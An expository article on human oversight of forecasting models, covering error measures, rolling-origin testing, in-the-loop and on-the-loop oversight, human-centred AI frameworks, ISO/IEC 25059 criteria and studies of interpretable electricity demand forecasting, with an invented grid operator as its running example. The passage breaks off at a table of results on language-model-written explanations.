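# Human-centred AI and human oversight in choosing and running forecasting models

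## How a forecasting system works and where people enter it

A forecasting model is a procedure that uses data about the past to estimate a future quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, next month's sales or the chance that a borrower will default. Once an organisation uses a model regularly, the model becomes part of a forecasting system, which also includes its data feeds, the people who use its output and the decisions based on that output. Human-centred AI is a way of designing and judging AI systems by how well they serve people and leave them in control. Applying it to forecasting means looking at the whole system, because people act at nearly every point in it.

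Consider an electricity grid operator that issues 100 regional next-day demand forecasts every day. (The operator is invented, and so is every figure attached to it.)

### One forecast, from data to decision

On a given afternoon, data feeds for one region deliver recent meter readings, a weather forecast and the calendar, which matters because demand is different on public holidays. The model combines these into a forecast of the next day's electricity demand in megawatts (MW). A forecaster in the control room reads the figure, perhaps changes it, and passes it to the schedulers, who decide how much generation to have ready. The next day, everybody can compare the forecast with actual demand.

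People are involved from the start of a forecasting task. *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, from OTexts' free online textbook, lists defining the problem as the first step and often the hardest. Somebody has to find out who needs the forecast and what they will do with it.

The schedulers' decision is also separate from the forecast. OTexts' *Key principles* describes a company that raises its forecast because spare stock costs much less than lost sales. That may be good business, but the adjustment belongs in planning. Similarly, if a shortage on the grid costs far more than an idle power station, the schedulers should hold a reserve on top of the forecast. If the forecaster adds the reserve to the forecast without telling them, the schedulers may add it again, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the model was wrong or the forecaster was being cautious.

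The simplest output is a point forecast, a single number such as 1,000 MW. At least in principle, that number summarises a distribution of possible outcomes. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a point forecast as one statistic of that distribution, its mean or median. A probabilistic forecast describes more of the distribution, such as a 90% chance that demand will fall between 920 and 1,080 MW. The range is more useful to schedulers because the reserve they need depends on how wrong the number could be. The invented operator issues point forecasts, which make errors easier to count.

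Every forecast also has an origin, the last data point available when it is made, and a horizon, the time from the origin to the moment being forecast. The horizon is easy to get wrong. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that supposedly forecasts one day ahead but takes summary statistics for the whole current day as input, so nobody can run it before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they get it the next morning, on the same day it is meant to predict.

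### Testing a model on the past

Forecasters can't score a forecast until they know the outcome, so they test models on past data. They hold back the most recent data, fit the model to the rest, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Doing this once is called fixed-origin evaluation. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or a sudden shift in level during the test period can make a poor model look better than a good one.

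Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successive starting dates. In Svetunkov's example, which has 25 observations, the first forecast starts from observation 15 and covers the next three. Then observation 16 joins the known data, the forecaster re-estimates the model, and the second forecast covers observations 17 to 19. The eighth and last round starts from observation 22. This gives eight forecasts at each distance (one, two and three steps ahead), so the forecaster can see whether a model that is accurate at one step is much less accurate at three. If data are scarce, the first round can start from observation 17, with the horizon shrinking at the end, which gives eight one-step forecasts, seven two-step and six three-step.

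When testing a model, the forecaster can let the training data keep growing or drop the oldest observation each time a new one comes in. Some statistical models are fully refitted at every forecast origin, while machine-learning models more often take in the new data and are retrained only occasionally. A sensible test matches what the organisation will do in daily use.

Leakage, where information from the test period gets into a model, can make the model look more accurate than it is. Hewamalage and colleagues show this with a series for which the best possible forecast, in theory, is the last known value. That forecast had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) of 3.46. A model with leakage scored 3.12 and appeared to beat the theoretical best, but without leakage the error was 5.65.

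The other problem is that the future may differ from the past. If the level of a series jumps abruptly after launch and never did so in the historical data, even a rolling-origin test will badly understate future errors, and splitting the data differently won't fix this. This is one of the better reasons to have a person monitor the system after launch.

### Measuring the error

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the sign and takes the average:

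$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} |y_i - f_i|$$

where $y_i$ is the actual value, $f_i$ the forecast and $H$ the number of forecasts. Dropping the sign means that too high and too low count alike. In the example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, demand turns out to be 8, and forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2. (A model that errs mostly in one direction has a bias, which MAE can't reveal. Averaging the errors with their signs left on does.)

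Suppose a bakery sells 52, 47 and 55 loaves on three days, against forecasts of 50, 51 and 52. The absolute errors are 2, 4 and 3, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 3 loaves. Whether that is good depends on how much sales vary, which the MAE doesn't show. An MAE of 10 is presumably fine for a series that averages 1,000 and terrible for one that averages 1.

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) deals with this by dividing the MAE by the average error of the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observed value. The naïve forecast's error is measured on the data used to fit the model. If the bakery sold 50, 54, 48, 53 and 48 loaves on the five days before the test, the naïve forecast would have missed by 4, 6, 5 and 5, or 5 on average. With an MAE of 3, the MASE is 3 / 5 = 0.6. A value below 1 means the model's average error was smaller than the naïve forecast's average error on the earlier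 data.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) because the usual accuracy measures often failed. Percentage errors, for example, divide by the actual value, so they can't be calculated when that value is zero. One of the paper's three example series, monthly sales of a lubricant, included months with no sales. Of the measures the paper tabulated, only MASE worked on all three series.

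The divisor in MASE is normally the naïve forecast's one-step error, so a model forecasting many steps ahead can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naïve forecast over that longer distance. For data with a regular cycle, *Evaluating forecast accuracy* uses a seasonal version, in which the naïve forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. For daily electricity demand, Monday's forecast would be the previous Monday's value, which is a fairer benchmark than Sunday's and harder to beat.

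The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works differently, and requires no held-back data:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters the forecaster estimates from the data and $L$ is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. A lower value is better. One more parameter adds 2 to the first term, so it lowers the value only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 1. The first term penalises extra parameters because a model with enough of them can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

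Forecasting software relies on AIC or related criteria because AIC is automatic and takes little computation, but it is a weak guide to how well a model will forecast. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, point out that the likelihood generally reflects one-step-ahead errors, so AIC can favour a model that does well one step ahead but worse at the horizon the user cares about. They also applied four common models to 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition. The model with the lowest AIC was the best of the four on later data in 36% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

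A held-out test can also score forecasts from any process, including a person's guess or an average of several models. Averages are worth including in the comparison because *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, cites multiple studies in which combining forecasts significantly improved on individual models.

### Five tasks for judgment

None of these measures removes people from the process. Petropoulos and colleagues list five tasks in which practitioners can apply judgment. In the grid operator's case they would look like this:

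1. Defining the candidate models: which models does the operator compare in the first place?
2. Selecting a model: which candidate, or which combination, goes into use?
3. Setting parameters: how quickly, for example, should the model respond to a recent change in demand?
4. Producing forecasts: a forecaster estimates demand directly, say for a region with a new factory and no history.
5. Adjusting forecasts: a forecaster changes the model's figure because of something absent from the data, such as a planned shutdown.

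Most research on judgment in forecasting concerns the last two. That is an odd balance, given that most of the leading software leaves the final choice of model to a person, and that Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, cites work finding selection by judgment much more common in practice than automatic selection. (In the experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues, people chose roughly as well as AIC did.)

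*Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) lists three reasons for using judgment: a lack of data, expert knowledge that the data don't capture, and a lack of the skills or systems to produce a formal forecast. Only expert knowledge is a reason to expect a person to forecast better than a working model; the other two are practical. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people can be very good at spotting abnormal departures from past patterns, but also see patterns where there are none.

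The fifth task no longer necessarily involves a person, so a procedure described as "model forecast, then expert adjustment" could now be carried out entirely by software. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the revision step, which demand planners have traditionally done, to a large language model agent restricted to a set of permitted actions backed by evidence. In *JudgeCast* (2026), a language model labels the expected effect of each outside factor on a five-point scale, from strongly downward to strongly upward, and the labels together determine a numerical adjustment.

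### In the loop, on the loop, in command

If a person takes part, it matters when they see the forecast and what they can do about it. An overseer is a person assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. An overseer makes an override by replacing or adjusting a model's forecast.

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, define terms for human oversight in hospitals that also suit forecasting. With a human in the loop, someone reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human on the loop, the system starts an action without prior review, and staff check afterwards or handle the cases that meet preset criteria for escalation.

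At the grid operator, an overseer in the loop approves each of the 100 forecasts before the schedulers get it. At three minutes per forecast, this takes five hours a day, most of it spent approving forecasts without changes. An overseer on the loop watches for trouble while the forecasts go straight to the schedulers. This saves the five hours, but it works only if the overseer can still correct an error after finding it, and next-day forecasts leave little time for that.

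The phrase "in command" is less clear. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines it as ultimate human authority over the system, including its objectives. But its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's predictions in a clinical trial, which looks the same as being in the loop. The term is more useful if it means authority over the system as a whole, including whether to use a model, for which decisions, and when to withdraw it. The head of the control room can be in command in this sense and decide whether the overseers are in the loop or on it.

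### Two candidate models and two rates

The operator is choosing between two models. Model A is slightly more accurate but hard to interpret. Model B is easier to interpret, so an overseer has a better chance of working out why it produced a given figure.

| (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | hard | easier |
| Mean absolute error | 40 MW | 42 MW |
| Share of forecasts that are faulty | 5% | 5% |
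| Extra error in a faulty forecast | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Mean absolute error without the faults | 30 MW | 32 MW |

A forecast is faulty if its error exceeds a limit fixed in advance, and sound otherwise. On an average day, each model produces 100 forecasts, of which 5 are faulty. Each faulty forecast has an extra error of 200 MW, so the faults add 0.05 × 200 = 10 MW to the average error. This raises the average from 30 to 40 MW for model A and from 32 to 42 MW for model B. The increase is five times the 2 MW gap between the models.

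How much of that 10 MW an overseer can remove depends first on whether the overseer overrides the right forecasts. This is measured by the hit rate, which is the share of faulty forecasts overridden, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound forecasts overridden. Both are needed because an overseer could get a perfect hit rate by overriding every forecast, or a false-alarm rate of zero by overriding none.

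Suppose that one day an overseer overrides 3 of the 5 faulty forecasts and 19 of the 95 sound ones. (These counts are illustrative and don't come from either model.) The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, but 19 of the 22 overrides changed sound forecasts. Because faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. A hit also means only that the overseer overrode a faulty forecast. The replacement may be better or worse than the model's figure, and finding out requires a separate comparison of their errors once actual demand is known.

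## What human-centred AI means

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate describe how well an overseer uses control over a forecasting model. Human-centred AI concerns how much control people should have and who should have it, and its advocates don't all agree.

### Two axes instead of one scale

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. One of his examples is a phone camera. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, but users see the picture before they take it. If the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it, they can touch the screen to refocus.

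Shneiderman was arguing against a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer acts on its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. Each step up means more automation and less human control, so a designer can't increase both. The six levels of autonomy for self-driving cars have the same trade-off.

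The invented grid operator could organise its forecasting in several ways, which land in different places on the two accounts:

| Arrangement (invented) | Older scale | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster estimates demand without a model | level 1 | low | high |
| An overseer approves each forecast but sees only the number | level 5 | high | low |
| An overseer sees the inputs and has limited time to veto a forecast | level 6 | high | high |
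| Forecasts go straight to the schedulers and the overseer finds out later | level 7 | high | low |

With the second axis added, control depends on what people can see, understand and undo, as well as on who acts last. In practice, an overseer who must approve every forecast probably has less control than one with a veto, although the older scale ranks them the other way round. Somebody who sees only a number has no good reason to reject it and will approve nearly everything. Shneiderman's design principles therefore include a continuous display of whatever matters to the task, feedback on every action, and actions that people can take quickly and reverse.

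The ratings in the last column are judgments, however, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control as a topic for future research. He describes spell checking as carefully designed to preserve user control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, uses his two axes and puts a word processor with a spell checker at low automation and low control. People are likely to disagree about more complex cases too, such as a demand model.

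The framework recommends different levels of human control for different tasks. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, so Shneiderman accepts low human control and asks for extensive testing and monitoring instead. Playing the piano calls for high human control and low automation, because the purpose is to do it yourself. He recommends both high automation and high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary.

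Arguably, demand forecasting is a predictable task on an ordinary day that can become a poorly understood one during a freak heatwave, even if nobody changes the model. Shneiderman's forecasting example is Google Flu Trends, a website that predicted flu outbreaks so that health officials could direct resources. He says that it did well at first, but that Google withdrew it after two years because the programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society.

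### The Handbook's account

Wei Xu's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives a much broader account and places the idea in a longer history. People had to adapt to machines through skill and training until after the Second World War, when engineers began to adapt machines to people. When personal computers spread in the 1980s, their makers designed them mainly for experts, and human-centred design arose in response. Xu thinks AI needs the same correction. Stanford University founded its institute for human-centred AI in 2018, and the first frameworks, including Xu's own, appeared soon afterwards.

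Under Xu's definition, AI should serve, augment and empower people, and should not harm or replace them. He breaks this down into nine principles:

- human augmentation
- human controllability
- ethical alignment
- user experience
- human-led collaboration
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and responsibility
- safety and reliability
- sustainability

Controllability is the closest of these to oversight. It means that people can understand, influence, oversee and override a system when necessary. In daily use, according to Xu, this requires operators to have enough awareness of the situation, an interface they can understand, and the authority to make the final decision. An override button at the grid operator would not be enough if the overseer couldn't see the weather data behind a forecast, or needed a manager's approval before pressing it.

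Xu applies the principles at four levels: the person using a system, the organisation, the network of connected organisations and systems, and society. Shneiderman also looks beyond the individual user, calling for sound technical practice to make systems reliable, open management to make them safe, and independent oversight to make them trustworthy. He rejects the idea of computers as teammates, while Xu accepts them as possible collaborators if people lead and keep the final authority.

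Other definitions in Xu's survey differ more. Desolda and colleagues (2025) require developers to involve users in designing, building and evaluating the system, in order to improve people's performance and satisfaction in specified tasks. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) include automation as well as augmentation among the purposes of human-centred AI. Capel and Brereton (2023) analysed over 250 studies and found four main themes: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, human-AI teaming, and ethical AI. The work ranged from algorithms that model people to design projects in which users take part.

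### Keeping the organisation in the loop

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that the right interface achieves little unless the organisation around it also changes. This socio-technical view treats people, organisational structure and technology as one system to design together. Somebody has to set aside time for reading explanations, decide who may adjust the output, and tell other departments about overrides that affect them. Somebody also has to notice when staff keep making the same correction, because that is a reason to change the system. For example, if the grid operator's overseers lower the forecast before every public holiday, the model probably needs better calendar data.

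Herrmann bases the argument on two cases of predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor data to anticipate equipment failures. Predictive maintenance is closely related to demand forecasting and has the same problem of telling real faults from false alarms.

Case A is a project in the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 staff. The software issued a warning when sensor readings crossed certain thresholds, and a plant operator then had to inspect the machine on site. During testing, many warnings were false alarms. Operators coped by pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent.

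The obvious remedy was to adjust the system, but people disagreed about who should do it. Middle managers considered allowing only a few "key users" to make changes, partly because they feared that employees would manipulate the software to avoid maintenance work. Plant operators objected that key users might be too far removed from the machines. They proposed that the people who work on the machines try out changes provisionally. A team of operators, foremen and specialists would then decide which changes to keep, checking them against past cases where appropriate. Herrmann considers this more human-centred than control by key users, but he grants that informal decisions can become hard to follow and that managers may experience them as a loss of control.

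Case B is the customer-service division of a pump manufacturer, which monitors pumps at customers' sites. Its older software applies fixed rules, so the company added machine learning to detect unusual readings that the rules miss. Service technicians and data analysts work out together why the software flagged a reading. The analysts find the pattern in the data, and the technicians judge whether it is a serious problem or rare but normal. Once they understand it, they add a rule to the older software, which can display the rule behind a warning. Herrmann admits this might look like unproductive extra work, but it gives the staff a feeling of control, and each group learns from the other.

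Case B matters for the choice between models A and B because it suggests that ease of interpretation depends on the help available to the overseer as well as on the model. Model A is hard for an overseer to interpret alone, but with a data analyst nearby to help, it might be easier to oversee than model B is without one.

The evidence is thin, though. The account of Case A draws on company documents and four in-depth interviews. Herrmann derived his organisational patterns from options that people in the two companies discussed, some of which nobody had tried, and he says the patterns lack empirical support. The cases show that people in a factory can dispute who has authority over an AI system, but not which way of settling the dispute prevents more breakdowns.

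### Does the label exclude anything?

Human-centred AI has such broad support that the term may not rule much out. In *We're only human after all*, a critique of the approach, Ryan (2025) counts more than 1,600 academic texts that use the term and 27 universities with laboratories for it. Microsoft, IBM, Google, the G7 and the World Bank use it too, though probably not all in the same sense.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) argues that all AI involves human thinking, and that hiding this makes it harder to centre people. If that is right, human involvement can't be what makes a system human-centred. Even a demand model that runs without an overseer depends on the people who chose its data and decided what counts as an error.

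The definitions exclude some systems. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Herrmann also rates poorly a maintenance workflow in which the software proposes every step and a supervisor only approves them. A human is in the loop, but the work is monotonous and encourages too much trust in the software, and a supervisor in charge of a series of machines may lack the detailed knowledge needed to disagree.

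Different definitions exclude different systems. Suppose the grid operator buys a finished model from a supplier who never spoke to a forecaster, but the model comes with an excellent screen for checking and changing forecasts. It does well on Shneiderman's two axes but fails the definition by Desolda and colleagues, because users had no part in its development. An organisation that can choose its definition afterwards can probably call most products human-centred.

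Xu concedes much of this. He writes that many of the principles are abstract, that ethical, fair and responsible AI overlap, and that principles often conflict, for instance when a more explainable system performs worse. In response, he proposes a hierarchy that starts with broad goals and moves through principles and design guidelines to measurable requirements for a product. At the grid operator, the principle of controllability might lead to a guideline that overseers should be able to question an unusual forecast before it goes out, and then to a requirement that the screen show the inputs that most affected the forecast.

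This is a good answer to the objection that the principles are too abstract to use, but a weaker answer to the objection that they are vague, because two teams could derive different measurable requirements from the same principle.

### Whose needs count

In many of Shneiderman's examples, the person in control also benefits. The photographer gets the picture, and the resident who sets the thermostat gets a warm room. In forecasting, these are usually different people. The grid operator's overseers might prefer model B because they can work out what it is doing. Managers might prefer the model that takes up the fewest staff hours, and schedulers might prefer the one with the smallest errors. Households never see a forecast, but a bad one can raise their bills or, at worst, cause a power cut.

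A definition built around users excludes the households. Xu's four levels include them, but when principles conflict, he recommends a balance that suits the context and does not say who should decide it.

Two philosophical critiques are relevant to this gap. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that prominent texts describe "the human" in terms of five characteristics, including universalism (roughly, treating people as all alike) and individualism (roughly, considering them one at a time). It draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that human life is essentially political and that the field should take this into account. The car factory dispute fits this argument well, because managers and operators disagreed about who should hold authority, which a list of universal human needs doesn't settle.

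*A plea for inhuman centred AI* starts from the work of another philosopher, Jean-François Lyotard, and connects the debate to human vulnerability and epistemic injustice. Epistemic injustice means wronging people as knowers, for example by discounting what they know because of who they are. A rule that bars plant operators from adjusting warnings about their own machines might be a case of it.

Both critiques keep the concept of human-centred AI and propose a richer version of it. Neither philosopher explains how the grid operator should weigh an overseer's preference against a household's bill, but the operator can at least state whose losses it counts before it compares the models.

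### When control and benefit conflict

People with control over forecasts can also make them worse (a later section covers the evidence). On the illustrative day with 3 hits and 19 false alarms, three perfect corrections would remove a total of 600 MW of extra error. The other 19 overrides would cancel that gain if they added an average of about 32 MW of error each, and a higher average would make the total error larger than with no overrides.

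Shneiderman counts excessive human control as a danger alongside excessive automation. He recommends guards that block the worst mistakes but otherwise leave people in charge. One of his examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medication by squeezing a trigger. The pump typically refuses another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and also limits the total over a few hours. A grid operator could similarly let overseers change a forecast freely within a certain range, but ask for a second opinion on larger changes. His framework has no general rule for where high control becomes excessive, so the operator would have to find the limit by looking at results.

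HFES's *Book Review* (2022), a human-factors review of Shneiderman's later book, interprets the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. On a strict reading, control comes first, so an organisation would keep the overseer's full powers even if using them made the forecasts worse. The 2020 paper is more flexible because it allows for tasks where people should have little control.

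Some writers also value control for its own sake. Herrmann describes control and oversight as a psychological need as well as a way of reducing risk, and he would accept some loss of efficiency to give people a sense of control. This is a legitimate aim for an employer, but it becomes a problem when nobody states it, because an organisation can then justify an overseer's powers on grounds of public safety when those powers mainly serve the overseer's job satisfaction.

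Herrmann argues that the more an organisation accepts its AI as unreliable and unfinished, the more it needs human skills. As a rule for choosing models, this would favour bad ones. A demand model with twice as many faulty forecasts would give overseers more interesting work, but it would also make electricity more expensive for households. Herrmann calls this a contradiction that organisations have to manage, because imperfect AI gives people a larger role but can also cause damage, inefficiency and stress. A sensible response is to count human involvement as a benefit only where it improves a result that somebody cares about, or where the organisation has openly decided to pay for it.

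### What a comparison of two models requires

Knowing that model B is easier to interpret than model A isn't enough to tell whether it is more human-centred. We also need to know who is interpreting the models and what they are trying to do.

The operator first has to specify who will use the models, because a data analyst with a free afternoon may well rank them differently from an overseer with 100 forecasts to approve. It also has to specify the task. Someone can understand how a model works in general without noticing that today's forecast for one region relies on a broken weather feed, and only noticing this helps to stop the faulty forecast.

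Finally, it needs a property that somebody can observe, such as whether an overseer on the evening shift can find the input behind an unusual forecast within three minutes. The operator can test this with both models, but can't observe "supports human control" directly. If overseers succeed equally often with each model, model B's easier interpretation makes no difference to that task, and model A's average error is still 2 MW lower.

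## Turning human-centred aims into criteria for comparing models

A team looking for measurable criteria might start with ISO/IEC 25059, the closest match among published international standards. It sets out a quality model for AI systems, which is roughly a checklist of properties to specify and evaluate. ISO/IEC (2023) included two properties that concern human control. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard.

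Controllability and intervenability overlap, but the invented grid operator needs them for different tasks. An overseer needs controllability to lower a forecast because a factory will be closed tomorrow, and intervenability to switch the region to last week's demand after finding a broken weather feed. ISO/IEC explains intervenability as observing the system's state and moving it from unsafe to safe. The most useful phrase in both definitions is "in a timely manner", because it implies a deadline. At the grid operator, a correction is useful only if it reaches the schedulers before they commit the generation.

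However, these definitions are incomplete as measures because they mention a degree but give no unit for it. In its companion guidance on evaluation, ISO/IEC (2024) leaves exact measurements and thresholds open because they vary between systems. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) also argues that the available descriptions of controllability give designers too little guidance.

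ISO/IEC also allows the intervention to come from "a human or another external agent", so a demand model that only a second program could override might count as controllable. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, keeps both definitions and has the same loophole. It adds the helpful idea of a control point, a part of the interface where somebody can apply a control. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC intends it to replace the 2023 edition.

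The standard is good for checking a list of criteria for gaps, but it makes more sense to start with the people who use the forecasts when writing that list.

### What control-room staff needed

In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) turned human-centred aims into criteria for comparing models. They worked with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, a transmission system operator, which runs a high-voltage grid and serves an estimated 42 million people in 15 US states. The researchers had hourly data for the operator's 37 utility areas from January 2018 to September 2021, and for more than 100 individual nodes in one of those areas.

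Control-room staff there adjust forecasts for things the model doesn't take into account, sometimes quickly and with a lot at stake. Triebe and colleagues conclude that, to adjust a forecast with confidence or decide to leave it alone, staff need:

- a simple model that they can understand intuitively
- a clear account of how much each input contributed to this particular forecast
- a range that reflects how uncertain this particular situation is

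Staff also need the number of forecasts and models to stay manageable.

These needs ruled out many leading deep-learning models before any comparison of accuracy, because they are hard to interpret. The researchers also rejected large forecasting models pre-trained on unrelated data, partly for the same reason. Their own model, hits-GAM, adds up separate components for trend, season, recent demand, temperature and holidays. Two of these are small neural networks, so the researchers' objection was to models that are opaque as a whole. With hits-GAM, an overseer can still see how many megawatts the temperature component added on a hot afternoon.

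The researchers trained the models on data up to the end of 2020 and tested them on the first nine months of 2021, using the forecast made at 2 pm for the following day. These are the average results for the 37 utility areas:

| Model | Mean absolute error (MW) | Mean percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve (demand 48 hours earlier) | 190 | 9.5% | 1.00 |
| ARIMA (a standard statistical model) | 156 | 7.4% | 0.77 |
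| k-nearest neighbours (uses similar past days) | 114 | 5.8% | 0.61 |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 109 | 5.5% | 0.59 |
| hits-GAM | 78 | 4.2% | 0.58 |

In megawatts, hits-GAM's error was 28% lower than XGBoost's. In MASE, which puts large and small areas on the same scale, the two models were almost equal, and the median area's error was slightly lower with XGBoost (0.54 against 0.56). Much of hits-GAM's advantage in megawatts came from areas with large errors. The highest error for any area was 724 MW with XGBoost and 359 MW with hits-GAM. The error in megawatts probably matters more to schedulers, because they have to balance megawatts.

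The interpretable model outperformed the four alternatives in the table, but none of them was a deep-learning model, so we can't tell from the study how much meeting the staff's requirements reduced accuracy. Triebe and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that probably reduces it. Because hits-GAM adds its components together, it can't represent a temperature effect that differs between weekdays and weekends, and they know of no fix that would keep the model interpretable enough. They also claim that staff can adjust its forecasts with "unprecedented confidence and accuracy", but they support this with worked examples rather than a trial in which staff made adjustments.

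### Six criteria and their measures

The invented operator could turn needs like these into six criteria, each with something to measure before it chooses a model:

| Criterion | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in ordinary and rare conditions | mean absolute error on ordinary days, and separately on holidays, in extreme weather and with faulty data |
| Calibrated uncertainty | share of outcomes that fall inside the 90% range, and the width of that range |
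| Predictable behaviour | how well overseers can predict a hidden forecast from the model's inputs and explanations |
| Ease of correction | minutes from noticing a fault to getting a corrected forecast to the schedulers |
| Stability | average change between successive forecasts for the same hour |
| Monitoring work | overseer hours per day |

### Accuracy on ordinary and rare days

Models with the same average error can perform very differently on sound and faulty forecasts. Model A's sound forecasts miss by about 30 MW on average and its faulty ones by about 230 MW. Another model could have the same overall average with slightly smaller errors on sound forecasts and much larger errors on faulty ones, which would make it a worse basis for planning reserves.

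ISO/IEC calls the missing property robustness, which means staying correct under any circumstances, including unfamiliar or invalid input data. The simplest way to measure it is to report the error separately for each condition, but rare conditions produce little data. If the test year contained six days of extreme heat, the operator would have 600 regional forecasts for those days, but the regions share much of the same weather, so the evidence is closer to six observations than to 600.

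ISO/IEC also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when somebody changes an input. For example, the operator could raise the input temperature for a summer afternoon from 35°C to 38°C. The demand forecast should rise, because people use more air conditioning. (In the data used by Triebe and colleagues, demand rose as the temperature moved away from about 14°C in either direction.) This test works even if the region has never reached 38°C, but it can only show that the forecast moves in the right direction, not by the right amount.

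### Calibrated uncertainty

A forecaster's 90% ranges are calibrated if demand falls inside them 90% of the time. If demand does so only 75% of the time, the ranges are too narrow and the schedulers will hold too little reserve. The hypothetical operator issues point forecasts, so it would need ranges from both candidate models to compare their calibration.

A range that is calibrated on average can still be unreliable on the days when the schedulers most need it. Suppose that demand falls inside the range in 840 of 900 forecasts for ordinary days and in 60 of 100 for days with extreme weather. That is exactly 90% overall, but demand falls outside the range on 40% of the days with extreme weather. Triebe and colleagues therefore wanted ranges that vary with the season, the weather and recent demand.

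Width matters as well, because a range from zero to infinity always contains the outcome. To fit their ranges, Triebe and colleagues used pinball loss, which takes account of both problems. For a forecast $q$ that demand $y$ should stay below with probability $\tau$, the loss is:

$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.95, demand 10 MW above the forecast limit produces a loss of 9.5, and demand 10 MW below it produces a loss of 0.5. The loss therefore penalises setting the limit too low much more than setting it too high. The same formula can score candidate models on later data. The accuracy figures for hits-GAM all concern its point forecasts, so they don't show whether its ranges were calibrated.

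### Can overseers predict the model?

An overseer who understands a model should be able to guess roughly what it will forecast from a given set of inputs. Researchers call this forward simulatability. Testing for it is a better way to assess interpretability than asking people whether they like an explanation, but it is harder to do than it looks.

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard for a transformer, a type of neural network, with 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from paper-pulp production. None worked in power, but like power operators, they watch slow processes and act on forecasts. The dashboard showed the forecast, how often the key value would fall within certain intervals, the importance of each sensor and, on request, the sensor readings. The sessions were held on site, in a separate room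 to avoid interfering with production.

Each operator explored the explanations while thinking aloud, and then compared them. Next, a facilitator covered a new forecast with a piece of paper. The operator, who could still see the explanations, pointed to where the forecast would go and said how much it would rise or fall. Operators also answered interview questions and a short questionnaire about their satisfaction.

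Most operators ignored the explanations when making their prediction. Only 2 of 7 in pulp production and 2 of 6 in mining relied on them, and those four had shown a better understanding of them earlier. The others used the sensors they normally watch to work out where the process was heading. (The counts don't match the stated group sizes, and the paper doesn't explain why.) All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they needed. Follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally use, which a questionnaire alone might have missed.

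When a model is right, someone can predict its forecast by predicting the process itself, without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. The grid operator could hide 20 sound forecasts and 20 faulty ones. An overseer who only predicts demand well would match the model on most of the sound forecasts but few of the faulty ones. Only someone who understands the model would also predict its mistakes, and those are the cases in which understanding it is useful.

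Adding written explanations is one way to try to make an opaque model like A more predictable. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also stood in for human readers, making 2,730 judgments over five experiments. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality.

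| Task for the language models | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing the main inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five past cases | 36.4% | 40.5% |
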